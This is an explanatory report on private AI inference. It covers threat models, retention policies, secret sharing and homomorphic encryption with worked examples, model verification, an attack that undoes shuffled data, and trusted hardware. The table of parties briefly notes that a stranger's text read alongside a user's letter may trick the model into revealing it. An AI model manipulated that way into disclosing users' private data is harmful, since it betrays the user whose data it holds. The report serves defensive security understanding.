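# Private AI inference: what its cryptographic guarantees protect and what they leave exposed

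## Who can read a prompt, and what private inference promises

Private inference means running an AI model on a user's data so that the operator of the computers cannot read the input or the output. Inference is the use of a trained model, and the prompt is the text a user gives it. Few phones have the memory and processing power to run the strongest models, so an app usually sends the prompt to a data centre, where the operator of an ordinary service could read it.

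Suppose a patient gets a letter from a hospital's cardiology clinic. The letter, written in medical jargon, gives the patient's name, a diagnosis and a change of medicine. The patient pastes it into an app and asks a hosted model, one that runs on a company's servers, to summarize it in plain words.

### From the device to the answer

The app adds a developer's standing instructions, such as to keep answers short, to the letter and sends both over an encrypted connection. Anyone intercepting the traffic sees only ciphertext, or scrambled text. The server has a key to the connection and decrypts what arrives, and from then on the letter is in its memory as ordinary text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts them to numbers. The model combines these with its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, to produce the summary one token at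 a time. The server then encrypts the summary and sends it to the phone. It may also save both the letter and the summary to disk.

Security engineers sort these stages into three states of data. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, describes data crossing a network as "in transit", data in storage as "at rest" and data being processed as "in use". Encryption for data in transit and at rest is now routine. It protects the data from eavesdroppers and from thieves who steal a disk, but not from the company that holds the keys. According to its *Security* documentation page, the AI company SpaceXSI by default stores requests and responses "encrypted at rest" for 30 days in case it needs to audit suspected abuse. Such an audit requires that someone at the company be able to decrypt them.

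Data are harder to protect while in use. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes that a cloud operator can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, even if the data are protected in storage and on the network. A virtual machine is a computer made of software, and several share one physical machine. *Confidential computing*, from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), adds that an unauthorised person may also modify data in use. The summary of the cardiology letter could then contain the wrong dose.

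This exposure comes from the arithmetic of the model, not from careless engineering. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the model's matrix multiplications need direct access to the values of the prompt and the weights, and give direct access to the answer. A server that computes in the ordinary way therefore has to hold the letter in readable form while the model works on it.

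### The parties

Besides the user, at least eight kinds of party have some connection with the letter. The inference provider operates the computers that run the model. The term covers the provider's staff and anyone who has broken into those machines, since an intruder sees whatever the staff could see. Many providers rent their hardware from a cloud operator, which owns the machines and the building. The model designer trained the model, or fine-tuned it with further examples, and so determined how it behaves. The prompt author wrote the standing instructions that came with the letter. A hardware maker built the processors. A network observer, such as the patient's internet company, carries or watches the traffic.

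Two other parties are easy to overlook. The first is whoever wrote the text that the model reads. Here that is the clinic, but an assistant with access to an inbox reads text from anyone who knows the address. The second is governments, which can order most of the other parties to hand over data or change how a system works.

Researchers usually consider fewer parties. Papers on encrypted computation tend to include only a client and a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running AI agents on users' own devices, treats the model's provider, the provider of the agent's code and the outside applications as mutually distrustful. A proof about only a client and a server cannot represent a conflict between the user and the person who wrote the model's instructions, because the model in such a proof is just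 a function that both sides have agreed to compute.

In practice, one company often fills several of these roles. Google's *Private AI Compute*, announced in November 2025, runs Google's Gemini models on Google's infrastructure, so Google is the model designer, inference provider and cloud operator. Apple shares the roles with other companies. In June 2026 it announced, in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, that its private inference system would extend from its own data centres to Google Cloud. NVIDIA supplies the processors there and describes the models as custom-built by Apple and Google together.

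Who can read a prompt can also depend on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several channels on which Anthropic processes the data, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, processes it on its model service, Amazon Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for two recent Claude models, AWS retains all traffic for up to 30 days by default, may have people review what its classifiers flag, and does not share the retained text with Anthropic. If a health app switched from one of Anthropic's channels to Bedrock, it would change who could read the cardiology letter, and its users might not notice.

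### Threat models

Whether a system keeps the letter private depends on whom its designers set out to resist. They state this in a threat model, which lists the adversaries, what those adversaries can do, and what the designers assume they will not do. (NIST, the US standards agency, defines the activity more broadly in its glossary entry *threat modeling*, as risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system.)

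What private inference can promise depends heavily on whether the server is semi-honest or malicious, a standard distinction set out in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007). A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Such a server would summarise the letter as agreed, but keep every message and try to work out the diagnosis from them. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, so a malicious server might run a different program or return a summary that leaves out the change of medicine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another.

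*Cachemir* (2026), a system for inference on encrypted prompts, assumes that both client and server are semi-honest and describes this as the standard model in the field. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a fuller example in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, where they run an openly available language model on encrypted prompts. They assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which is another name for semi-honest, and protect the prompt and everything the server computes from it. They treat the model's weights, the running time and the length of the prompt as public, so the server would learn how many tokens the cardiology letter contains. They exclude malicious servers, denial of service and side channels, which leak information through timing, message size or memory patterns. Unlike their system, *Cachemir* also aims to hide the company's weights from the user.

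*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) gives an economic reason to assume a semi-honest server, which is that a cloud provider depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if tampering were detected. The argument is reasonable for decisions a large firm makes as a company. It is weaker for tampering that nobody can detect, and it hardly applies to an intruder or a disloyal employee, who has no business to lose. If "provider" includes those people, as it should for a medical letter, a semi-honest model leaves out some of the most likely attackers.

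Designers of protected hardware usually assume a stronger attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the attacker complete control of every machine and network resource outside the protected area. The Confidential Computing Consortium, however, aims only to ensure that accessing the data is "not an economically or logically viable attack" for a machine's operator. Its scope includes simple physical attacks, such as extracting the contents of chilled memory chips, but excludes invasive attacks on the processor and tampering during its manufacture.

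ANSSI groups possible attackers into other tenants of the same machine, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. It says the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security target, which makes their promise narrower than the Consortium's. ANSSI also doubts the technology's protection against malicious administrators, the attackers it is meant to stop. It advises against relying on protected hardware when the cloud operator may carry out targeted, active attacks, and recommends a trusted operator or dedicated machines instead. It still values the technology as an extra layer of defence.

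### A promise and a guarantee

Most companies that handle sensitive prompts today protect them by policy. The strongest common policy is zero data retention (ZDR), which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as "a clear promise" that OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing the request. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and these may contain both prompts and responses.

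OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it approves, and even for them it retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic does not offer ZDR on its consumer plans, so a patient who pasted the letter into an ordinary Claude account would not be covered. Where ZDR applies, Anthropic may still keep flagged material for up to two years.

A company can also revise its policy. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even for organisations with a ZDR arrangement, though it has exempted some. It says it needs the data because certain attacks become visible only across many requests. It also says that its staff cannot read the retained conversations by default, and that it logs every exception. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers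 for particular models, after written notice. Both companies publish these terms, but a hospital that built its software around ZDR in May 2026 may have had to choose in June between keeping ZDR and using the newest model.

A more basic limit is that ZDR covers only what happens after the answer is sent. While the model is working, the letter is still readable in memory, and an intruder who copies it then can keep it regardless of any retention policy.

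In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green distinguishes a technical guarantee from a promise to users. A company can promise not to read prompts, or it can build a system that prevents it from reading them. Apple has stated the second aim about as strongly as anyone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, its 2024 description of the system, Apple requires that personal data stay unavailable even to its own staff, including during processing, and argues that guarantees are strongest when they are "entirely technically enforceable".

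Green also shows how narrow a technical guarantee can be. In his hypothetical, Apple's messaging service delivers a message securely, but the recipient's phone then uploads the text to other servers, where Apple can read it. The encryption would have worked as intended, yet customers would still feel misled. Private inference has a similar limit. It can stop the operator of the computers from reading the cardiology letter, but it doesn't restrict what the model does with the letter's contents.

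### Two families of method

One family of methods keeps the letter encrypted throughout. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on ciphertexts and returns an encrypted summary that only the patient's device can open. With secure multiparty computation, several parties compute the summary jointly while each keeps its own input hidden. The secrecy rests on mathematics and on assumptions about behaviour, such as that the parties to a joint computation do not pool what they know. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that homomorphic encryption alone cannot show that the server carried out the right operations, and rates its speed as low.

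The other family, confidential inference, lets the model work on readable text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the code running there. This approach is much faster than encryption, but Green judges it much weaker because it depends on a company getting a great deal of complicated hardware and software right. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the provider decrypts the prompt on arrival and then passes it to the TEE. The provider can read the prompt before it reaches the TEE in that design, so the user gets private inference only if decryption happens solely inside the TEE.

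The table shows the protection these methods aim to provide against each party, assuming they work as intended. One company may appear in several rows, and the protection in one row does not apply to the others.

| Party | Part in the example | Does private inference aim to keep the letter's content from it? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sends the letter and reads the summary | No; the letter is the user's own |
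| Inference provider | Runs the model | Yes; this is the main purpose |
| Cloud operator | Owns the machines that the provider rents | Yes, but confidential inference excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Model designer | Trained the model | Only if it tries to read the letter on the servers; not if it trained the model to pass content on |
| Prompt author | Wrote the standing instructions | Only if it tries to read the letter on the servers; not if its instructions tell the model to pass content on |
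| Hardware maker | Built the servers' processors | Yes with encrypted computation; no with confidential inference, where the user has to trust it |
| Network observer | Carries or watches the traffic | Yes for the text, which ordinary encryption in transit already hides; no for message sizes and timing |
| Senders of text | The clinic, or a stranger whose text the model reads alongside the letter | No; the clinic knows the content, and a stranger's text may trick the model into revealing it |
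| Governments | Can issue orders to the other parties | Partly; the provider has no readable copy to surrender, but orders to other parties remain possible |

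## Computing on encrypted prompts

A language model works mostly by multiplying and adding. It multiplies the numbers that represent the cardiology letter by its weights, adds up the products, applies a few nonlinear functions, and repeats this through dozens of layers. A server that computes on encrypted data has to take the same steps with numbers it cannot read.

### Secret sharing

Most secure multiparty computation is based on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares and gives one to each server. This example uses arithmetic modulo 101, where only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so 113 and 12 are the same number. Suppose one of the numbers representing the letter is x = 12. The patient's phone picks a random number, say 70, and sends it to server A. It sends 43 to server B, because 70 + 43 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101. Server A can't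 rule out any value of x from 0 to 100, because each value corresponds to exactly one possible share at server B. The same is true for server B, so neither share alone gives any information about x.

To add two shared numbers, each server adds the two shares it holds, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying x by a weight w is harder because it requires multiplying A's share of x by B's share of w, and neither server has both. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A third party, or an earlier protocol between the servers, prepares the triple and splits it into shares without access to x or w.

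Let w = 5, a = 20 and b = 7. Then c = 140, which is 39 modulo 101. The servers might hold these shares:

| Number | Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 70 | 43 |
| w | 5 | 88 | 18 |
| a | 20 | 33 | 88 |
| b | 7 | 50 | 58 |
| c | 39 | 90 | 50 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of w. The servers then exchange the results, which "opens" two numbers to both of them: x − a = −8 and w − b = −2. These are safe to open because a and b are random and unknown to either server. The product follows from an identity:

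xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)

With the numbers filled in, the formula gives 39 − 56 − 40 + 16 = −41, which is 60 modulo 101, the same as 12 × 5. Neither server can compute that sum alone, since neither knows a, b or c. Instead, each puts its own shares into the formula, and only server A adds the final 16. Server A gets 90 − 400 − 66 + 16 = −360, which is 44 modulo 101. Server B gets 50 − 464 − 176 = −590, which is 16. The two results are shares of 60, and neither server has learned 12, 5 or 60.

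Each triple can be used for only one multiplication. If the servers masked a second input with the same a, they could subtract one opened value from the other and find the difference between the inputs.

### From one product to a layer

Real systems use a far larger modulus, usually a power of two. The numbers inside a model are fractions, so the software multiplies them by a fixed scale factor and rounds them to integers. Multiplying two scaled numbers squares the scale factor, so the servers run a short extra protocol to restore it.

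A layer of the model multiplies a whole list of inputs x by a table of weights W. If the weights are public, the servers need no triples for this. Each multiplies its own share of x by W, and the two results add up to Wx. If the weights are secret, the servers can use one large triple for the whole layer, made of a random table B, a random list a and their product c = Ba. The identity has the same form as before:

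Wx = c + B(x − a) + (W − B)a + (W − B)(x − a)

This requires much less traffic. A square layer with 4,096 inputs has about 16.8 million weights, and multiplying them one at a time would require the servers to open two masked numbers per weight. With the large triple, they open W − B once and then only 4,096 masked inputs for each token. They can reuse B because it always hides the same weights, but they need a fresh a for each token.

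Layers also contain operations other than addition and multiplication, such as comparison and division. The servers have to build these from many small protocols, most of which require them to exchange messages, so a slow connection between the servers delays every layer.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, and only the phone holds the key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, a system for long documents, give the defining property, which in simplified notation is:

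Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) ≈ f(x)

Here x is the input, f is the model, Enc and Dec are encryption and decryption, and Eval is the procedure the server follows to apply f to a ciphertext. Some schemes give exactly f(x). Systems for language models mostly use CKKS (named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song), which gives a close approximation of f(x) and suits the fractional numbers in a model.

A simplified ciphertext shows why this is possible. Let the secret key be a list of numbers s. To encrypt a message m, the phone picks a random list u and a small random error e, computes v = u·s + m + e modulo some large number, and sends the pair (u, v). With the key, the phone can subtract u·s and recover m + e, which is close enough to m. A server that adds two such pairs gets a valid encryption of the sum of the messages without seeing either one. Without the errors, anyone who knew enough messages could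 find s by solving linear equations. Finding s despite the errors is called the learning with errors (LWE) problem, and cryptographers know of no efficient way to solve it.

CKKS uses Ring-LWE, a variant that replaces the lists with polynomials and lets one ciphertext carry thousands of numbers in separate slots. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses polynomials of degree 65,536, which have room for 32,768 numbers, and fills half of the slots. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, and it can rotate a ciphertext's contents so that each number moves to another slot.

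These operations are enough to multiply by a table of weights. For example, suppose a layer's two outputs are 2x + 3y and 4x + 5y, and a ciphertext holds (x, y). The server multiplies the ciphertext slot by slot by (2, 5), which gives (2x, 5y). It then rotates the original to (y, x) and multiplies that by (3, 4), which gives (3y, 4x). Adding the two products gives both outputs at once. Rotations are slow, so much of the research concerns how to arrange the numbers in the slots. Fan and colleagues cut the running time by a factor of 4.5 with the same model, prompt and hardware, largely by changing that arrangement.

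The errors limit how many operations the server can perform. They add up when it adds ciphertexts and grow much faster when it multiplies them. CKKS controls the growth by giving each fresh ciphertext a fixed number of levels and using up one at every multiplication. When the levels run out, the server has to bootstrap the ciphertext, which effectively means running the decryption procedure on it while everything, including the key, stays encrypted. Bootstrapping restores most of the levels but adds a little more approximation error. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a bootstrap leaves 13 usable levels and takes 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, which is about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Their optimised version still needs 1,072 bootstraps to generate one token with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and at that rate bootstrapping takes up nearly three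 quarters of the running time.

### Functions that are not polynomials

Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, but a language model also uses other functions. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, which requires exponentials and a division. GELU, a smooth function applied to each number separately, includes the integral of the bell curve, and Llama models use a related function called SiLU. CKKS cannot evaluate these functions directly, so designers replace them with polynomials that approximate them over a chosen range of inputs.

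The width of that range largely determines how much computation is needed. By the standard bound that Fan and colleagues cite, doubling the width doubles the polynomial degree that guarantees enough accuracy, and a higher degree uses more levels. Language models widen the range because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Fan and colleagues adopt two remedies from earlier work. One places a fixed, public string of tokens before the prompt to absorb the extreme values that occur at the start of a text. The other uses a rotation matrix to mix the model's internal values so that no single value stands out, and changes the weights to compensate.

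A polynomial approximation can be very inaccurate outside its range. Fan and colleagues set their ranges by running the model on two collections of general English text. They note that some prompts may still fall outside these ranges, so they add safety margins and checks. Kanpak and Unat compare their encrypted model with the ordinary one token by token and find steps where the two produce different tokens. Such an approximation does not affect privacy, but it changes the model, and somebody needs to test that change before using the model for a medical letter.

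The alternative is to compute these functions with an interactive protocol. Zhu and colleagues do the large multiplications under CKKS, then convert the numbers into shares held by the user's device and the server. The two compute the functions together and convert the results back to CKKS. This avoids bootstrapping, but the user's device has to stay connected and do part of the computation.

### What a security proof establishes

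Cryptographers define privacy by comparing what the server saw with a forgery. Call everything the server receives and computes during a run its view. The protocol keeps the letter private if an efficient program, the simulator, can produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell from the real one. The simulator gets only the server's own input, such as the model's weights, and whatever information the protocol openly allows to leak:

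View(x, weights) ≈ Sim(weights, permitted leakage)

If the server had a method for extracting the diagnosis from its view, that method could not work on the fake view, because the simulator never had the letter. The server could then use the method to tell the real view from the fake one, which contradicts the proof.

For the secret-sharing example, the simulator uses random numbers in place of the shares and the opened −8 and −2. For homomorphic encryption, it encrypts zeros. Kanpak and Unat prove that their server's view is indistinguishable from the public settings and keys together with encryptions of zero.

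The leakage that a security definition permits matters as much as the proof. Zhu and colleagues allow the server to learn the model's architecture, the length of the input, the size and timing of messages, and whether the run ended early. The definition also takes the function f as given, so it doesn't restrict what f does with the letter.

### What the proofs assume

Simple secret sharing assumes that the servers do not collude. It does not rely on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, since a single share is just a random number. Servers A and B can recover the letter by adding their shares, and they could do so years later from stored copies without the patient ever finding out. The protection therefore depends on how independent the two operators are, and two departments of one company would offer little.

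Most of these systems also assume semi-honest servers, though this assumption matters less for homomorphic encryption than it appears to. A malicious server that receives one encrypted prompt and no further messages from the phone still has only ciphertexts, so the main harm it can do is return a wrong answer. It can learn more if the phone reacts to what it decrypts. With CKKS, disclosing the exact decrypted numbers is also dangerous. In the simplified scheme above, decryption computes v − u·s, so a server that knows u, v and the exact result has a linear equation in the secret key s, and enough of these equations reveal the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their client never returns a decryption result to the server. An app that attached raw decrypted output to its error reports could break the guarantee.

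Bootstrapping also assumes circular security, meaning that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under that same key. Kanpak and Unat point out that every homomorphic system that bootstraps relies on this assumption.

The assumption that Ring-LWE is hard has attracted the most attention recently. Solving an LWE problem is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Ring-LWE, the polynomial version, produces lattices with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that exploits this structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that for a fixed number of polynomial components, the running time is roughly n^(log n), where n is the degree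 of the polynomials. That grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, a blog post written shortly before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded that Ring-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory, though he considered the attack impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an update in which Aaronson adds the qualification that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank (the number of components).

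Much of the reassurance since then has been about the US government's post-quantum standards, which protect connections and signatures. CIRG estimates that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NIST (2026), the agency that issues the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack works only for extremely large degrees, whereas the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

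CKKS is not one of those standards, and the reassurance does not easily extend to it. The encryption standard, ML-KEM, keeps the degree at 256 and gains security by adding components. CKKS uses a single component with a very large degree (65,536 in Kanpak and Unat's system), and its polynomial rings belong to the family that the attack targets. Ignoring constants, n^(log n) is 2^64 for degree 256 and 2^256 for degree 65,536, so multiplying the degree by 256 makes the exponent only four times as large. These figures show why a large degree may add less security against quantum computers than designers had thought, but they leave out enormous constants and so don't estimate how much computation an attack would take. CKKS also uses a much larger modulus than ML-KEM, and Ryan lists the modulus and the size of the errors among the factors that decide whether an attack succeeds. How much security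 margin remains is unknown until someone works out the computation needed to attack CKKS with the settings used in practice.

Nobody can yet use the algorithm to read an encrypted prompt, since that would take a large quantum computer and much improvement to the algorithm. The risk is to data that must stay secret for a long time. A server could store the encrypted cardiology letter today and attack it in twenty years, when the diagnosis may still matter to the patient. Aaronson favours falling back on lattices without the extra structure, which need larger keys. This would especially reduce the efficiency of homomorphic encryption, which relies on the polynomial structure to fit thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

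Two other results from the same weeks are less important for CKKS. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote when prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, describes an attack for ordinary computers that is slightly faster than exponential. The attack depends on theorems in other recent preprints, and the paper disclaims any practical attack. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses could still matter for secret sharing, because the shares usually travel over ordinary encrypted connections. An observer who recorded both connections and later broke their encryption could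 add up the shares to recover the secret.

### What it costs

Early systems for private inference handled small networks. CryptoNets showed in 2016 that a server could run a neural network on encrypted data. In 2022, Iron combined homomorphic encryption with interactive protocols for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2023, PUMA used secret sharing among three servers to run LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and took about five minutes to produce one token. Most systems that Zhu and colleagues survey reported results on inputs of only 128 tokens.

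Recent systems are faster, but they measure different things:

| System | Method | Model | Hardware | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 366.4 seconds for one pass over a 128-token prompt |
| *Cachemir* | Homomorphic encryption; tokens chosen outside the encrypted computation | Llama 3 8B | GPU | Under 100 seconds per output token |
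| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic encryption; server chooses tokens under encryption | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 4,630 seconds for the prompt, then 544 seconds per output token |
| Zhu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption with secret sharing | 12-layer Mamba model | One A100 | 77.3 minutes for a 2,048-token document |

The figure from Fan and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers reading the prompt, up to the point where the model can produce its first token, and excludes work on the user's device. *Cachemir* gives a more useful number for a conversation. It keeps the results of earlier tokens in an encrypted cache, so each new token requires work on one position rather than the whole text. At 100 seconds per token, a 100-token summary of the cardiology letter would take nearly three hours, plus the time to read the letter. A data-centre GPU running the same model without encryption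 produces a token in roughly a hundredth of a second, so the encrypted version is around 10,000 times slower. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times for homomorphic encryption as background, but does not measure it.

*Cachemir* also leaves the choice of each token outside the encrypted computation. After every step, the user's device has to decrypt the model's scores, pick the next token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat move this choice to the server. Their server computes an encrypted list with a one at the winning token's position and zeros elsewhere, then multiplies it by the table of all tokens to fetch the right entry without learning which it was. The patient could then send the letter, close the app and collect the summary later. When Kanpak and Unat left the choice to the user's device, the server's running time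 fell by only 2.2%, and the device had to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 small. For Llama 3 8B, they project 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token, even with a cache and a context of only 32 tokens.

Multiparty systems are much faster. Agyemang and colleagues put their slowdown at a hundred to a thousand times, again as background. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) probably has the best recent result. Its two-server protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, a leading multiparty system from 2024, and the paper reports no extra work for the servers beyond running the original model. The protocol scales to Llama 2 70B, for which the user's device stores 179 megabytes instead of the 140 gigabytes it would need to run the model itself. It is designed for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.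 This makes the low overhead more plausible, since servers can apply public weights to their shares without exchanging messages, but it also means that a company that wants to keep its model secret can't use the protocol.

At these speeds, homomorphic encryption suits short jobs that can run overnight on models much smaller than the strongest ones, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A provider that wanted to screen prompts for abuse would also have to run its filter under encryption, which would add more computation. Two-server protocols are closer to ordinary use, if a user can find two operators who will run the computation together but not otherwise collude.

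### Checking which model ran

Encrypting the prompt does not prove that the right model processed it. The provider could charge the patient for a large model but run a small one to save money. It would still learn nothing about the letter, but the summary might be worse.

A provider could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the user that a computation was correct without revealing anything else. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, say that even the best of these proofs make inference thousands of times slower. They propose a check that needs less computation and relies on the server being unable to read the prompt. The user's device inserts a few extra tokens, called sentinels, at random places in the prompt. It also adjusts the model's attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another, so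 that the sentinels and the original tokens do not affect each other. A trusted party has already computed a large public table of the scores that the correct model gives for the sentinels. If the returned scores match the table, the right model probably ran.

The scores are a distinctive fingerprint of a model. In tests on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters, running the same model under different conditions changed its scores by a distance of at most about 11. The smallest distance for an altered model was 471, after a single step of fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues, who use this distance measure, recommend treating scores as a match if the distance is below a threshold of 15 to 20.

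With three sentinels in a 100-token prompt, a server has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all their positions. But if it leaves out just one token at random, it has a 97% chance of avoiding the sentinels and passing the check. Pal and colleagues observe that this would save a dishonest provider very little computation. That is a fair answer if the provider's motive is money, but an attacker may want to spoil medical summaries, and the missing token could be the word "not". The method also doesn't check the random choice among likely tokens unless the provider adds a separate proof for that step.

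Gupta and colleagues build verification into the protocol, so the client can check the result against information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. Most of the other systems assume semi-honest servers, but this protocol allows both servers to be malicious. Its main condition on their behavior is that they do not collude.

### Schemes that only shuffle the data

Because real encryption takes so much computation, some designers disguise the numbers instead. Pal and colleagues list these "statistical" methods separately from homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation. In a common version, the user shuffles a list of numbers and the server applies a function such as GELU to it. Because GELU treats each number separately, the results come out in the same shuffled order, a property mathematicians call equivariance. The server works on ordinary numbers at close to ordinary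 speed, and the user undoes the shuffle at the end.

*Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that shuffled values from inside a model can reveal the prompt. An attacker doesn't need to find the order, so shuffling can fail even when the number of possible orders is huge. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that number has more than 13,000 digits.

The weakness arises because a language model's internal values at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. A provider that has the model can therefore try every token in the vocabulary as the first token, compute the values each would produce, and sort them by size. It sorts the shuffled values it received from the user in the same way. Sorting cancels the shuffle, so the right token is the closest match, and the provider moves on to the second position. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens,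 so recovering a 300-token letter would take about 38 million trials, which is feasible for a commercial model provider.

The shuffled data had no simulator-based proof, and the attack shows why that matters. A simulator without the letter could not have produced values that match the letter's tokens one by one. Searching outgoing requests for sensitive text, as Agyemang and colleagues do to measure leakage, can miss this problem. By that measure, they record zero leakage for split inference, in which the user's device runs a model's first layers and sends on the intermediate values, because no readable tokens leave the device. They also warn that an attacker can sometimes decode those values back into the input.

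## Processing prompts inside protected hardware

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the secrecy of the cardiology letter depends on the processor blocking its owner from reading part of the memory, and on the patient's app being able to check remotely which program is running there.

### How the processor keeps the operator out

Cloud companies run their customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine's memory and processor time among them. A cloud operator can read its customers' memory through the hypervisor, and adding more software cannot prevent this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one kernel module (an add-on to the core of the operating system) isolates a program, another could turn that isolation off.

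A confidential virtual machine relies on the processor to isolate it. Intel calls its version of the technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. The hypervisor gets ciphertext if it copies the memory or tries to read the registers, which hold the numbers the processor is currently working on. The processor also disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters inside the virtual machine. These are debugging tools that an operator could use to follow a program step by step.

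The operator still decides when the virtual machine runs, and still carries its network traffic. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents the Canadian AI company's protected service, therefore warns that the operator can stop the service at any time. It also says that side channels and attacks by people with deep physical access to the hardware remain risks.

Memory encryption protects the letter only from access outside the virtual machine. Any program inside can read the letter, and the encryption does not stop that program from saving it or sending it to someone. Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates a single process and leaves the operating system outside. TDX and SEV-SNP enclose the operating system too, which makes it easier to run existing AI software but means far more code could leak the letter. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private inference on hardware that anyone can buy,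 removes remote login, the command shell and every privileged account from its virtual machine. To rely on such precautions, a patient has to know that the server is running that stripped-down software.

### Adding a GPU

Large models run mostly on GPUs or other accelerators, which are separate chips connected to the main processor. The letter has to cross that connection and then sit in the accelerator's own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the letter.

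One approach is to build the protection into the accelerator, which isolates its memory, switches off its debugging features and signs its own attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can decrypt the prompt, and software on the main processor passes along the ciphertext. More commonly, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor decrypts the prompt, re-encrypts it for the accelerator and sends it there.

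NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with a confidential mode, usually works in the second way. The inference software on the main processor needs the readable letter because it has to split the text into tokens and tell the GPU what to compute. The H100 cannot directly access the virtual machine's protected memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer outside that memory. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it. According to *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024), this extra copying and encryption is unavoidable on the H100, but NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips should reduce it.

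Published accounts disagree about whether data are encrypted in the GPU's memory. *OpenPcc* describes that memory as encrypted, whereas Li and colleagues state that NVIDIA's confidential mode isolates it without encrypting it. The hypervisor cannot read the memory in either case, but the difference matters if an attacker can physically access the memory chips.

The other approach, bridging, attaches an accelerator without such features to the main processor's TEE. The hardware or hypervisor can reserve the connection for the TEE, or the designer can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight", because the prompt crosses the connection unencrypted. The accelerator also needs a way to isolate its memory and turn off its monitoring tools.

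Both descriptions treat the accelerator as a single device. The largest models run on many accelerators joined by fast links, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the security of those links in their paper. A provider serving such a model confidentially has to protect every link as well as every chip.

### What happens during one request

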